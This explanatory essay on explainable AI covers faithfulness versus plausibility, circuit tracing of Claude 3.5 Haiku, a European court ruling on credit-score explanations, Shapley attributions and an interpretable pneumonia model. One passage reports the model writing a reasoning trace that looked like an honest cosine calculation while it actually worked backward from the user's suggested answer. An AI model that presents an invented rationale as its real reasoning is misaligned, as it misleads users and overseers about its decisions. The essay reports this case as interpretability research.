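# Explaining AI decisions: what counts as a full explanation and how experts check one

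## What an explanation of a decision is, and what would make it full

Explainable AI is the field of research that tries to explain why an AI system produced a particular output, such as a refused loan, a suggested diagnosis or the answer to a sum. Most such systems learn their behaviour from data, so there is no written rule to look up, and researchers have to construct the explanation separately. *Feature attribution* methods give each input a share of the credit or blame for the output. A *counterfactual explanation* states which change in the inputs would have changed the decision. Users can also ask a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to explain its own output.

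### One decision, three answers to "why"

A woman of 32, thirty weeks pregnant, has severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure is 162/98 and her liver enzymes are slightly high. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic gave this case to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller language models, and had it name the one further symptom to ask about. It answered "visual disturbances". *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines what produced that answer.

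Directly after its answer, the model explained that the case strongly suggested pre-eclampsia, a dangerous disorder of pregnancy marked by high blood pressure, and that visual disturbances are a warning sign of the severe form. This is a *post-hoc rationale*, an account of a decision that the model or a separate method produces after the decision or alongside it, with no guarantee that the account describes the cause. The explanation is medically sound, but it came too late to have caused the answer.

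If a user had asked for the reasoning first, the model would have gone through the findings in writing before naming a symptom. The text a language model writes before its final answer is its *reasoning trace*, or chain of thought. Because the model processes its own earlier words as it produces the next ones, a trace can influence the answer, unlike an explanation written afterward, though it may not have done so in a given case.

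Lindsey and colleagues sought a different kind of explanation, a *mechanistic account*, which describes the internal computation that produced an output and which researchers test by intervening on that computation. They built a second model that imitates the original using more readable parts, called features, each of which tends to respond to a recognisable concept. They then traced how the features influenced one another. Features for pregnancy, followed by those for blood pressure, were by far the strongest inputs to a group of features for pre-eclampsia, and those for the other symptoms contributed less. The pre-eclampsia features in turn promoted the answer about vision. Features for gallbladder and bile-duct disease were also active. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features in the original model, its most likely answer changed to a question about decreased appetite,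 a common symptom of gallbladder disease.

So the written rationale included the right diagnosis but omitted the rival diagnosis and how much weight the pregnancy had. The mechanistic account is also partial, as Lindsey and colleagues stress, because many other features were active and their diagram leaves most of them out.

### Faithful, plausible, or both

Two terms are now central to the discussion. *Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation reflects what produced the decision, and *plausibility* is how convincing the explanation is to a reader, whether or not it is faithful. Both terms are older, but the insistence on keeping them apart goes back to Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), who found in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that researchers often conflated them, which they considered dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will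 reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge will act on it.

Lindsey and colleagues found an explanation of this kind in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked the model to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by five, and told it that the user had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The model's reasoning trace read like an ordinary calculation, with 0.8 as the cosine, so a reader with only the trace could not have known that the model got 0.8 by dividing the user's 4 by five. When the researchers suppressed the features for "4" or for division by five, the model moved away from 0.8, and when they changed the suggested answer, the trace consistently arrived at the new one.

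The opposite failure, an explanation that is faithful but too long for anyone to follow, is easier to produce. *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) uses the example of ResNet, a popular image classifier with about fifty million learned parameters, which performs about ten billion arithmetic operations to classify one picture. A printout of those operations would be perfectly faithful, but reading it at one operation per second, day and night, would take more than three hundred years.

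Faithfulness comes in degrees between these extremes. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an explanation people can use only approximates the model's reasoning, so it loses information and must be wrong for some inputs. They call strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" and want researchers to establish when an explanation is faithful enough for a given model, task or range of inputs.

### Why completeness pulls against intelligibility

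The *completeness* of an explanation is how much it covers of what produced the decision. In Gilpin and colleagues' practical version, an explanation is more complete when it lets people anticipate the system's behaviour in more situations. By that measure the ResNet printout is perfectly complete, and any change that makes it readable also makes it less complete. The same is true of giving a user the whole model and all its training data, an example from *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* (2025).

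Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, turned this tension into a theorem. Leaving aside small logarithmic terms, they proved that

*(expected log-perplexity of the system) + (length of the explanation) ≥ (expected complexity of the right output, given the input)*

Perplexity measures how badly a system predicts the right output, so the first term is small for a good system. Complexity here is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that turns the input into the output. The inequality holds because a completely faithful explanation lets one recompute the system's output probabilities. Adding a correction for the system's errors gives enough information to produce the right output, so the explanation and correction together can't be shorter than the shortest program that does this. When the right outputs are complex and the system performs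 well, the explanation therefore has to be long, and people can't read and remember very long explanations.

This theorem has limited bearing on single decisions. Suzuki and Wang call an explanation "completely faithful" if it fixes the system's behaviour on every input, and a refused loan applicant does not need that. The theorem also rules nothing out when the output is a plain yes or no, because writing down the word is enough to specify the answer, so the right-hand side of the inequality is close to zero. It does matter for systems that produce long texts or images, and for those Suzuki and Wang advise giving up on complete faithfulness and explaining the parts of the behaviour that are important for the application.

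In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) define a complete explanation as one that covers enough of the relevant behaviour, evidence or decision logic for its intended use. In one of their examples, a heat map correctly marks a lesion on a mammogram, but the radiologist had already found the lesion, and the map contains no risk factors, nothing that helps with diagnosis and no guidance on what to do next. This complaint is reasonable, but it concerns the radiologist's needs as much as the model. It seems cleaner to use "completeness" only for how much of the cause an explanation covers, and to treat fitness for a purpose as a question about who is reading.

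Gilpin and colleagues consider it unethical to give people a simplified description to increase their trust if they cannot understand its limits. They propose letting users ask for more detail, even though it will be harder to read.

### Five candidate standards

There is no accepted standard for calling a decision fully explained. Moshkovitz and colleagues report that the field has no consensus even on what constitutes an explanation, and that few of its papers define their goal formally. Terminology also varies. In interviews with 15 practitioners for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), ten used "explainability" for accounts of a model's output, whatever its inner workings, and ten used "interpretability" for an understanding of those workings, while some published work treats the two words as synonyms. *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable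 Machine Learning* (2019) listed whether an explanation is full among the questions that existing evaluation methods could not answer. The literature contains several candidate standards, and an explanation can meet one while failing another.

The most demanding candidate for a full explanation is one that gives the system's true reasons in terms that people understand. It must be both faithful and intelligible, and the cosine trace and the ResNet printout each fail a different one of these requirements.

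A person affected by a decision may be content with a much less complete explanation. Kyrimi, McLachlan and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI*, mention the rejected loan applicant who asks for the justification in order to check it against laws and rights. For this reader, an explanation is full once it contains enough to contest the decision, and one true counterfactual might suffice. Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that a counterfactual can be perfectly faithful and still useless if the applicant would have to change their age or race. Such a counterfactual wouldn't help the applicant get the loan, but it could be very useful for contesting the refusal.

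One can also avoid the problem by building an *interpretable-by-design model*, whose decision rule is simple enough for a person to read. The complete rule is then the full explanation. Moshkovitz and colleagues prefer such models where they are feasible, but note that nobody knows how to build a large language model this way. Jacovi and Goldberg add that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" needs checking like any other. For example, researchers had treated attention weights, the numbers that govern how strongly a language model draws on each word of its input, as a built-in explanation, but later experiments cast doubt on that.

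For large models, the nearest substitute is a mechanism that accounts for the behaviour. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and Lindsey and colleagues traced a route from Dallas to Texas and from there to Austin. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes the test: when the researchers replaced the internal representation of Texas with that of California, the answer became "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the intermediate step is real, but weaker evidence that it fully explains the answer, since the trace also contained a direct connection from Dallas to Austin. This standard is also hard to apply widely. The method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and a person needed several hours to work through a prompt of a few dozen words.

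The remaining candidate ignores the inside of the model and counts an explanation as good if it lets a reader predict what the model will do on related inputs. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measures this with other models as the predictors, and *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses people as well. Much depends here on an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg found in many tests of faithfulness, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. If that is false, and two models can reach the same answers by different reasoning, a reader may predict a model very well from an explanation that misdescribes its reasoning. This may not matter to someone who only wants to know when to rely on the system, but it matters a good deal to someone who wants to know whether the bank used their race.

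### What AI researchers expected, and what a health panel wanted

Most AI researchers who were asked in 2023 thought it unlikely that the most demanding standard would be met by 2028. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, published in a journal in October 2025, reports an October 2023 survey by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues, though most questions went to only some of them. One question was whether users of typical state-of-the-art systems in 2028 would be able to know the "true reasons" for a particular choice. This meant that the system correctly explains how it arrived at the choice internally, in terms people can follow, even if the choice is wrong. Of those who answered, 26% thought this very unlikely (a chance under 10%), 35% unlikely (10 to 40%), 20% gave it even odds, 15% thought it likely (60 to 90%) and 5% very likely.

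This forecast dates from 2023, before the tracing work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, and Grace and colleagues caution that their respondents, though experts in AI research, may lack skill at forecasting. The question also combines truth with intelligibility, so a pessimistic answer could come from doubts about either. Respondents were a little more hopeful about the longer run. The median respondent chose an even chance that at least some leading systems in 2043 could be trusted to explain their actions accurately.

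Kyrimi and colleagues asked experts what an explanation is in AI for health care. They used a Delphi study, in which a panel answers a questionnaire and then a second one revised using the first round's replies. They invited 135 people and 39 took part, 18 of them in both rounds. The panel combined clinicians, AI developers, and scholars of explanation from psychology, philosophy and law. In the first round, the panel rated fragments of published definitions. Many panelists objected that the exercise assumed a single definition exists, and replied that what counts as an explanation depends on who needs it and why.

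For the second round, Kyrimi and colleagues defined an explanation more loosely, as an output that helps users achieve their purpose. Agreement rose, but one participant pointed out that this definition did not distinguish the explanation from the prediction. The final definition addresses that objection by describing an explanation as a tool to give a user insight into how a model works, for a specific purpose, and into the reason for a particular output. Kyrimi and colleagues wrote it after the second round, so the panel never voted on it.

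When the panel rated what makes an explanation good, 97% rated fitting the explanation to its purpose as important, 94% comprehensibility, and 84% faithfulness. The second round had 32 people, so the gap between comprehensibility and faithfulness is three people, too few to conclude that experts care less about truth than clarity. But the questionnaire defined "faithful" as matching the system's inputs to its outputs, which does not cover how the system got from one to the other. The panel also judged it desirable for an explanation to be selective and *not* give the complete cause of an event. On this evidence, health experts do not want a full explanation, if "full" means complete. Patients might want something else, but the study included none, and none of the 17 regulators whom Kyrimi and colleagues invited replied.

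### Four questions for any explanation

Even without an agreed standard, we can ask the same four questions about any explanation, whether of a credit refusal or an arithmetic sum. Is it faithful to what produced the decision? Is it complete, or does it leave out something that made a difference? Can the applicant or the physician understand it, or only the engineer who built the system? And how did anyone check the explanation?

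People skip the last question most often, but Jacovi and Goldberg give a reason to be strict about it. They argue that people cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by judging its quality, because anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. Such judgements measure plausibility instead. Showing that people make better decisions with the explanation does not establish that it is faithful either. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words whenever its answer is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answer.

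The argument applies most strongly to a reader who has only the explanation. Someone who can intervene on the model, or who planted a fault in it beforehand, has independent knowledge of the cause and can check the explanation against it. An obstetrician shown Claude's note on pre-eclampsia has no such knowledge. She could expertly judge all the medicine in it to be correct and still not know that gallbladder disease had been a candidate diagnosis.

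## A refused phone contract in Vienna: the explanation owed to the person affected

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a contract that would have cost her €10 a month, because an automated credit assessment had rated her as not creditworthy enough. The assessment came from Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a company that specialises in credit assessments. The customer, whom the court papers call CK, complained to the Austrian data protection authority, and the dispute eventually reached the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union. Its 2025 ruling, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, concerns what explanation a company owes to a person affected by an automated decision.

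### A good score and a refusal

Dun & Bradstreet had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting" when it calculated her score. The authority ordered the company to explain more, and the company went to court, arguing that the rest was a trade secret. In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled for CK, because the company had not told her enough to understand how it arrived at the score. That decision became final, but the company disclosed nothing further. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, refused to act because it thought the company had already done enough. CK challenged the refusal before the Vienna Administrative Court, which then had to decide what explanation the company owed her.

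The company's account also seemed to be false. The information CK received, including her score, suggested that her credit standing was very good, but the refusal was based on an assessment that she could not pay €10 a month. Unlike most people who receive an explanation, CK could tell that something was wrong with hers, because it did not fit the refusal.

The Vienna court appointed an expert, who drew up a list of the minimum CK should receive:

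- the personal data that went into each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value the company assigned to her for each factor
- the intervals within which different data get the same value (an age band, for instance)

To let CK check all this, the expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. CK could recompute her own score from the formula and her values, and use the other people's scores to see whether the company really used that formula. But the list would contain other people's data, and the company regarded its method as secret. In 2022 the Vienna court therefore asked the Court of Justice how much of this the company had to disclose under EU law.

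### What the Court required

The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), entitles a person subject to a fully automated decision to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice held that this is a genuine right to an explanation. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result, in a concise and intelligible form. The person must be able to understand which of her data the company used and in what way. (The provisional English translation omits "in what way", but the French text of the judgment has it, and so does the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025).)

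The Court derived these requirements from the purpose of the right. The GDPR also allows people to express their views on an automated decision and to contest it, which they can hardly do without understanding the reasons for it. A rejected loan applicant who wants to contest the decision needs an explanation that meets the same standard.

A company cannot satisfy the law by handing over a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm, or a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. The ResNet printout would fail this test. The company must still find a way to explain the decision, however complex the system is. The Court objects to *merely* communicating a formula, so the expert's list could still be useful alongside a readable explanation. A formula short enough to put into a sentence might even count as a readable explanation itself.

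For a credit profile like CK's, the Court suggested a counterfactual explanation. The Vienna court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible if the company told CK to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. The expert had wanted much more. The explanation would still have to be about the real assessment. If the operator received a different profile from the one CK was given, she is entitled to see the operator's version, and the company must explain how it arrived at that result.

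The Vienna court had also asked whether the explanation must be detailed enough for CK to verify that the company based the decision on it. The Court answered only part of this question. It said that people can check the accuracy of their personal data under another part of the same article, but it did not require companies to make the explanation itself verifiable. The law therefore requires the explanation to be faithful, through the words "actually applied", but gives the applicant no way to test whether it is.

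Trade secrets do not remove the right to an explanation. Austrian law excluded access, as a rule, where it would compromise a business or trade secret, and the Court found this incompatible with the GDPR. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests case by case and decides how much the person may see. According to the commentary *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), consumers still cannot obtain the weighting of their data directly, though the authority now can. An official with the formula and CK's data could also recompute her score, but the Court did not require anyone to do so.

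In March 2025 Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade association for financial service providers to inform its members of the right as it applies to credit scoring.

### Two ways to explain a score of 45

The real formula remains unknown, but an invented one is enough to see what the two main methods of explanation provide. Suppose a lender calculates

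*score = 50 + 10 × (monthly income in thousands of euros) − 15 × (missed payments)*

and accepts anyone with 60 or more. An applicant earns €2,500 a month and has missed two payments, so her score is 50 + 25 − 30 = 45, and the lender refuses her.

A feature attribution needs a *baseline*, another case to compare the applicant's with. If the average applicant earns €3,000 and has missed 0.5 payments, the baseline score is 72.5. Our applicant scored 27.5 points lower. Her income is €500 below the average, which accounts for 5 of those points, and she has 1.5 more missed payments, which account for the other 22.5. The lender can therefore tell her that the refusal was mostly due to missed payments.

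A counterfactual explanation doesn't require comparing her with an average applicant. She would have scored 60 and got the loan with one missed payment fewer, or with an income of €4,000 and both missed payments still on her record. A decision usually has several counterfactuals, and someone has to choose which to give.

Both explanations are exact here, because the formula is so simple. But the attribution depends heavily on the baseline:

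| Baseline | Baseline score | Share of income | Share of missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average applicant (€3,000, 0.5 missed) | 72.5 | −5 | −22.5 |
| Applicant who was just accepted (€4,000, 2 missed) | 60 | −15 | 0 |
| Blank form (€0, 0 missed) | 50 | +25 | −30 |

The applicant, the formula and the refusal are the same in every row. Compared with the average applicant, she was refused mainly because of missed payments. Compared with the applicant who was only just accepted, she was refused solely because of her income. Compared with the blank form, her income counts in her favour. All three explanations are correct. "Why was I refused?" is short for "why was I refused when that other person was not?", so an attribution is hard to interpret unless the lender also says who the other person is.

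### When the inputs interact

In this formula, each input adds or subtracts its points regardless of the others. Most machine-learning models are not additive in this way. Suppose the lender deducts a further 20 points from anyone who earns under €2,800 *and* has missed more than one payment. Our applicant now scores 25, which is 47.5 below the average applicant, and it is no longer obvious how much of the difference to attribute to each input. If we start from the average applicant and change the income first, income lowers the score by 5 points and missed payments lower it by 42.5, because the extra deduction applies only after the second change. If we change the missed payments first, they lower the score by 22.5 and income lowers it by 25.

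The usual solution comes from game theory, where the Shapley value divides the winnings of a team among its members. It averages over all the orders in which one could make the changes. For *n* inputs, the share of input *i* is

*φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]*

The sum runs over every set *S* of inputs that does not contain *i*, and |S| is the number of inputs in the set. The term *v(S)* is the score when the inputs in *S* have the applicant's values and all the others have the baseline's. The second bracket is the effect of changing input *i* after those in *S*, and the first is the fraction of all orders in which exactly those inputs come before *i*. Two inputs have only two orders, so each input's share is a simple average. Income's share is the average of −5 and −25, which is −15, and the share for missed payments is the average of −42.5 and −22.5, which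 is −32.5. The shares add up to −47.5, the total change in the score, and each includes half the penalty.

Twenty inputs give about a million sets to evaluate, so software usually relies on sampling or shortcuts. SHAP, the best-known package, had 193 million downloads by February 2024, compared with 1.5 million for a popular package that generates counterfactuals (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025, *The explanation dialogues*).

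Other attribution methods divide the same 47.5 points differently. One simple method resets one input at a time to its average and records how much the score improves. Another multiplies the slope of the formula at the applicant's values by her distance from the average.

| Method | Income | Missed payments | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | −15 | −32.5 | −47.5 |
| Reset one input at a time | −25 | −42.5 | −67.5 |
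| Slope at the applicant's values | −5 | −22.5 | −27.5 |

Resetting counts the penalty twice, since correcting either input removes it. The slope misses it, since a slightly higher income would not lift her over €2,800. These methods agree on the additive formula but disagree when the inputs interact, because each measures something different. The Shapley value accounts for the whole difference, but it splits the penalty equally between income and missed payments by convention, and nothing in the lender's formula supports that split.

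Counterfactuals avoid this problem but give a less complete explanation. Under the new rule, one fewer missed payment would still have brought the applicant to exactly 60, because it would also have removed the penalty. An income of €4,000 would still have brought her to 60 as well. Since both counterfactuals are the same as under the old rule, she could not tell from them which rule the lender uses, or that there is a penalty.

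### How a lender could mislead with true statements

The easiest way for a lender to manipulate an explanation is to choose which baseline or counterfactual to use. It can pick a baseline that puts the blame on missed payments, or a harmless counterfactual that leaves out what it wants to hide. Suppose everyone starts with 65 points instead of 50, but people from our applicant's district lose 15, and there is no other penalty. Her score is still 45, and one missed payment fewer would still have been enough. A different address would also have been enough, but the lender need not mention it. The expert in CK's case listed address and sex among the data that might have gone into CK's score.

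Someone who controls the model can also make the attribution software produce misleading results. To calculate Shapley values against an average applicant, the software runs the model on mixtures of the applicant's values and the average ones, which can include values no real person has, such as half a missed payment. A lender could write a program that detects average values and hides a deduction whenever they appear. For example, a program with twenty inputs could deduct 20 points for living in a certain district, but only if every other input looks like a real applicant's. The deduction then appears only when all twenty inputs have the applicant's own values, so the Shapley formula divides it equally among them. The district is assigned one point of the deduction instead of twenty, although the shares still add up to the correct total.

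An auditor could expose this by submitting two realistic applications that differ only in the address. That requires access to the system, which CK did not have.

### What nine legal experts thought

State and colleagues asked legal experts to judge explanations of this kind. They contacted about thirty specialists in the GDPR and automated decisions, received nine usable questionnaires and held six follow-up interviews of about half an hour each. Participants were asked to imagine that they were a bank's internal legal consultant. The bank was fictional, but State and colleagues trained a real model on German credit data. The model was a random forest (a large collection of decision trees whose outputs are combined by vote) and was right about 81.5% of the time. They assumed that the bank's explanations accurately reflected the model, so the study does not address manipulation.

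The questionnaire covered four types of explanation. All nine participants saw a global SHAP plot, which shows how much each input matters across all customers. Each also saw two of three explanations of the individual refusal: a SHAP plot for that customer (eight people), counterfactual examples from a program called DiCE (six), or a pair of rules from a program called LORE, one explaining the refusal and the other showing how to get a different result (four). They judged each type twice, once for a customer the model had correctly classed as high-risk and once for a customer it had wrongly classed as high-risk.

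Most participants found the explanations hard to understand, incomplete and of little help in contesting the decision. The global plot did worst, since it contained nothing about the customer's own case. One participant wrote, "I would need additional training to understand and interpret the explanation", and another suspected that the plot misled customers into thinking they could improve their chances by moving money from savings to a current account. Participants also wanted information about the training data and how much each factor counted in the result. Several wanted plain text instead of plots. From the LORE rules, participants could not tell what would happen if the customer's circumstances changed in a different way from the one suggested, a gap our two counterfactuals also left.

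Participants liked the counterfactual examples best for contesting a decision, and a small majority thought them suitable for that purpose. But they considered them inadequate for checking that the decision was lawful and fair. One called them "great to make a customer happy" but no help in assessing the risk of discrimination. This matters for the Court's suggestion for CK, because a counterfactual may satisfy the legal duty to explain without showing whether a lender discriminated. The example of the hidden district suggests that the participant's concern was justified.

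Participants gave similar answers whether the model had been right or wrong about the customer. In both cases, they wanted to know how it worked.

Such a small study can show that a problem exists but not how common it is. A "small majority" among six people can depend on one of them, and each person's two judgements can't be counted as coming from two people. Even if six out of nine randomly chosen lawyers agreed on something, the share in the whole profession could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 92%. These nine were not a random sample, because State and colleagues chose whom to invite and most of those invited did not take part. The researchers do not claim that their findings are generally valid. The experts also judged what an average consumer would understand, but the study included no consumers. I trust the specific complaints, which readers can check against the explanations,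 more than the ranking of the methods.

### Does the AI Act's right to an explanation apply yet?

CK's right under the GDPR covers only fully automated decisions. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI according to risk, goes further and covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from a "high-risk" AI system listed in the law's Annex III, such as one that assesses people's creditworthiness. If the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The duty to explain falls on the organisation that uses the system, such as a bank, rather than on the developer. *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for such organisations by Agent Liability EU, points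 out that the right applies even if a human made the final decision. Article 86 does not cover AI safety components in critical infrastructure, and it does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right.

Formally, Article 86 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, although the main duties for high-risk systems have been postponed. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which came into force a few days before that date, postponed those duties because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For systems listed in Annex III, the new date is 2 December 2027. The postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the amendments change neither its text nor the Act's general starting date. The law firm Steptoe, in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, likewise concludes that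 dates stay the same for obligations that the amendments do not specifically address.

The right to an explanation under Article 86 may not be usable yet. Article 6, which classes Annex III systems as high-risk, is in Section 1 of Chapter III and so does not apply until December 2027. Article 86 could arguably apply sooner, because it refers to the list in Annex III, which already exists, and an explanation to a customer does not have to wait for technical standards. Article 111(2) is a greater obstacle. As amended, it applies the AI Act to operators of high-risk systems already in use before the Chapter III date only if the design of those systems changes significantly from that date on. For Annex III systems, this date is most naturally read as 2 December 2027, in which case the exemption covers every credit-scoring system now in use. An unchanged system could stay exempt after that date,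 although public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

So the right is formally in force, but someone refused credit today probably cannot rely on it. Courts may read the provisions differently, but until they do, a person in CK's position is better off relying on the GDPR, provided the decision was fully automated.

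## A pneumonia risk model that doctors could read in full

In the mid-1990s, a large project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals could then admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients, which is cheaper and also safer for them, because hospitals are dangerous for people with weak immune systems. Neural networks were the most accurate, but nobody could read them. The researchers chose a simpler method for real patients, largely because of a rule about asthma. In 2015, Caruana, Lou and colleagues described this project in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* and reanalyzed its data with a model designed to be interpretable.

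### The asthma rule

One of the project's methods produced readable if-then rules. According to one rule, pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying than other patients. The pattern in the records was real, even though asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. The records did not show who would have died without intensive care. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have withheld treatment from the patients it had been saving.

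The neural networks had learned from similar records, so the researchers assumed that the networks contained the same pattern. They could have fixed that, for instance by retraining without the asthma feature, but they rejected the networks because they could not tell what else needed fixing. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also receive aggressive treatment, and a network might therefore rate them as low-risk. The researchers went ahead with logistic regression, even though it was much less accurate on one dataset. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but it gives each feature a single weight, so they could correct the pattern by changing one number.

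Caruana and colleagues don't say who first noticed the rule, and they report no formal review of the models by physicians. So we can't tell from this case how often doctors would catch such a rule.

### How the model adds up a patient's risk

The 2015 study used records of 14,199 adults with pneumonia, about 11% of whom died. Each record had 46 features, including age, medical history, temperature, blood tests and chest X-ray findings. Caruana and colleagues fitted a *generalised additive model*, which has a separate curve for each feature. To work out a patient's risk, one reads the number of points off each curve at the patient's value and adds them up:

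*score = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(temperature) + … + terms for some pairs of features*

The formula *1 / (1 + e^(−score))* then converts the score into a probability of death. Each curve can take almost any shape, whereas in logistic regression it has to be a straight line. The age curve is flat up to 50, rises slowly until 66 and then climbs steeply until about 90.

A death rate of 10% corresponds to a baseline of about −2.2. A patient of 86 gets 0.35 points for her age, and a fever above 41.5°C adds at least one more. If her other features contribute nothing, her score is at least −0.85 and her risk is about 30% or more. A patient of 40 without the fever gets −0.27 points for age, which gives a score of −2.47 and a risk of about 8%. Anyone with the curves can repeat this calculation. The court's expert in Vienna wanted CK to be able to do the same with her credit score.

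The effect of one feature can depend on another. Among patients without cancer, risk rises with age, but among those with cancer it is highest for the youngest. The model therefore also has terms for ten of the 1,035 possible pairs of features, bringing the total to 56 terms. Each pair's term can be drawn as a heat map.

The asthma pattern appeared again in one of the model's 56 terms. Caruana and colleagues suggest either deleting the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma adds points. Each term averages zero points across the training patients, so deleting one doesn't make the model's predictions too high or too low overall. They also found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk. They suspect that these patients, too, received earlier or more aggressive care.

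### What a reader of the curves could miss

The earlier project also had readable models, but its researchers had not recognised the patterns for lung disease and chest pain. Even experts who can read a whole model may overlook something in it. They are most likely to notice a rule that contradicts what they know, and would have no reason to question a wrong rule that agrees with medical expectations.

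Experts can also think of a plausible explanation for almost any curve. The risk jumps slightly at 67, and Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement may have changed people's activity or health insurance. It jumps again at 86, perhaps because doctors treat very old patients differently, or by chance. It seems to fall after 100, which they attribute to the small number of such patients, though they add in a footnote that people who live that long may be genetically hardier. The study didn't test any of these explanations.

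Interactions make the curves harder to read. Age has its own curve but also appears in heat maps with cancer and with breathing rate, so a doctor who looked only at the age curve would misjudge the effect of age on a cancer patient. The model has no terms for combinations of three or more features, so if such a combination affects risk, some predictions will be wrong and the curves will not show the error.

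Correlated features complicate the repair. Caruana and colleagues point out that adding or removing a feature and retraining the model would change the curves of features correlated with it. Asthma and wheezing, for instance, presumably often occur together, so the wheezing term could still reflect some of the benefit of intensive care after someone deleted the asthma term. Redrawing the asthma term is also difficult. Someone has to decide how many points asthma should add, and the records are little help because most of the asthmatic patients in them had intensive care.

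A reader also has to understand the inputs. The records gave 91% of patients a heart rate of 0, which meant that nobody had measured it or that staff had assumed it was normal. No patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, so the curve has no data for the normal range. A blood urea level of 0 usually meant there had been no test, and it lowered the predicted risk, probably because doctors don't order the test for patients who look healthy. The blood urea feature therefore partly reflects a doctor's first impression. Caruana and colleagues discovered the gap in the heart rates because the curve looked strange, which is a point in favour of readable models. But a doctor who took the feature names literally would misunderstand the model even after reading every term.

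### When the explanation is the model

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for models that are interpretable by design, arguing that people should use them for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain black boxes. An explanation of an opaque model is a second, simpler account of it. An account that matched the model perfectly could replace it. Any other account is wrong somewhere, and the person affected can't tell whether it is wrong about her. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reason in the same way when they define faithfulness in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*. An additive model avoids this problem because it needs no second account: the curves that doctors read are the ones that produce the score.

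This argument is right about faithfulness, but the asthma term was faithful too. It correctly described how the model reached its predictions, yet acting on it would have been dangerous. Caruana and colleagues likewise note that their models accurately explain their own predictions, but that those predictions still rest on correlations.

Rudin also argued that readable models don't have to be less accurate, at least when the data consist of meaningful features, as medical records do. Caruana and colleagues' results support her. They compared models by AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient who died higher than a randomly chosen patient who survived (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). They also predicted which patients a hospital would readmit within 30 days.

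| Model | AUC, death from pneumonia | AUC, readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost (an opaque boosting method) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Additive model, single features only | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The comparison does not include a neural network. In the 1990s, neural networks outperformed logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same pneumonia data, which would put them roughly level with the additive model.

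Size is a more serious limit than accuracy. The readmission data had 3,956 features for each patient, and the model had 4,456 terms. At a minute per term, a doctor would need more than 74 hours to read it. Caruana and colleagues instead showed the six terms that contributed most to the risk for each of three patients. One patient had a 93% predicted chance of readmission, mainly because of frequent earlier hospital stays, including 19 in the previous year. The six terms are faithful to the model, but Caruana and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully explain a prediction.

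For a review of the whole model, they suggest sorting the terms by importance. The order depends on how importance is measured. A term that endangers a small group of patients may hardly affect overall accuracy, so sorting by accuracy would put it near the bottom of the list. Sorting by the largest effect on any single patient, another of their measures, would be more likely to bring it to a doctor's attention.

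### Would good test results have been enough?

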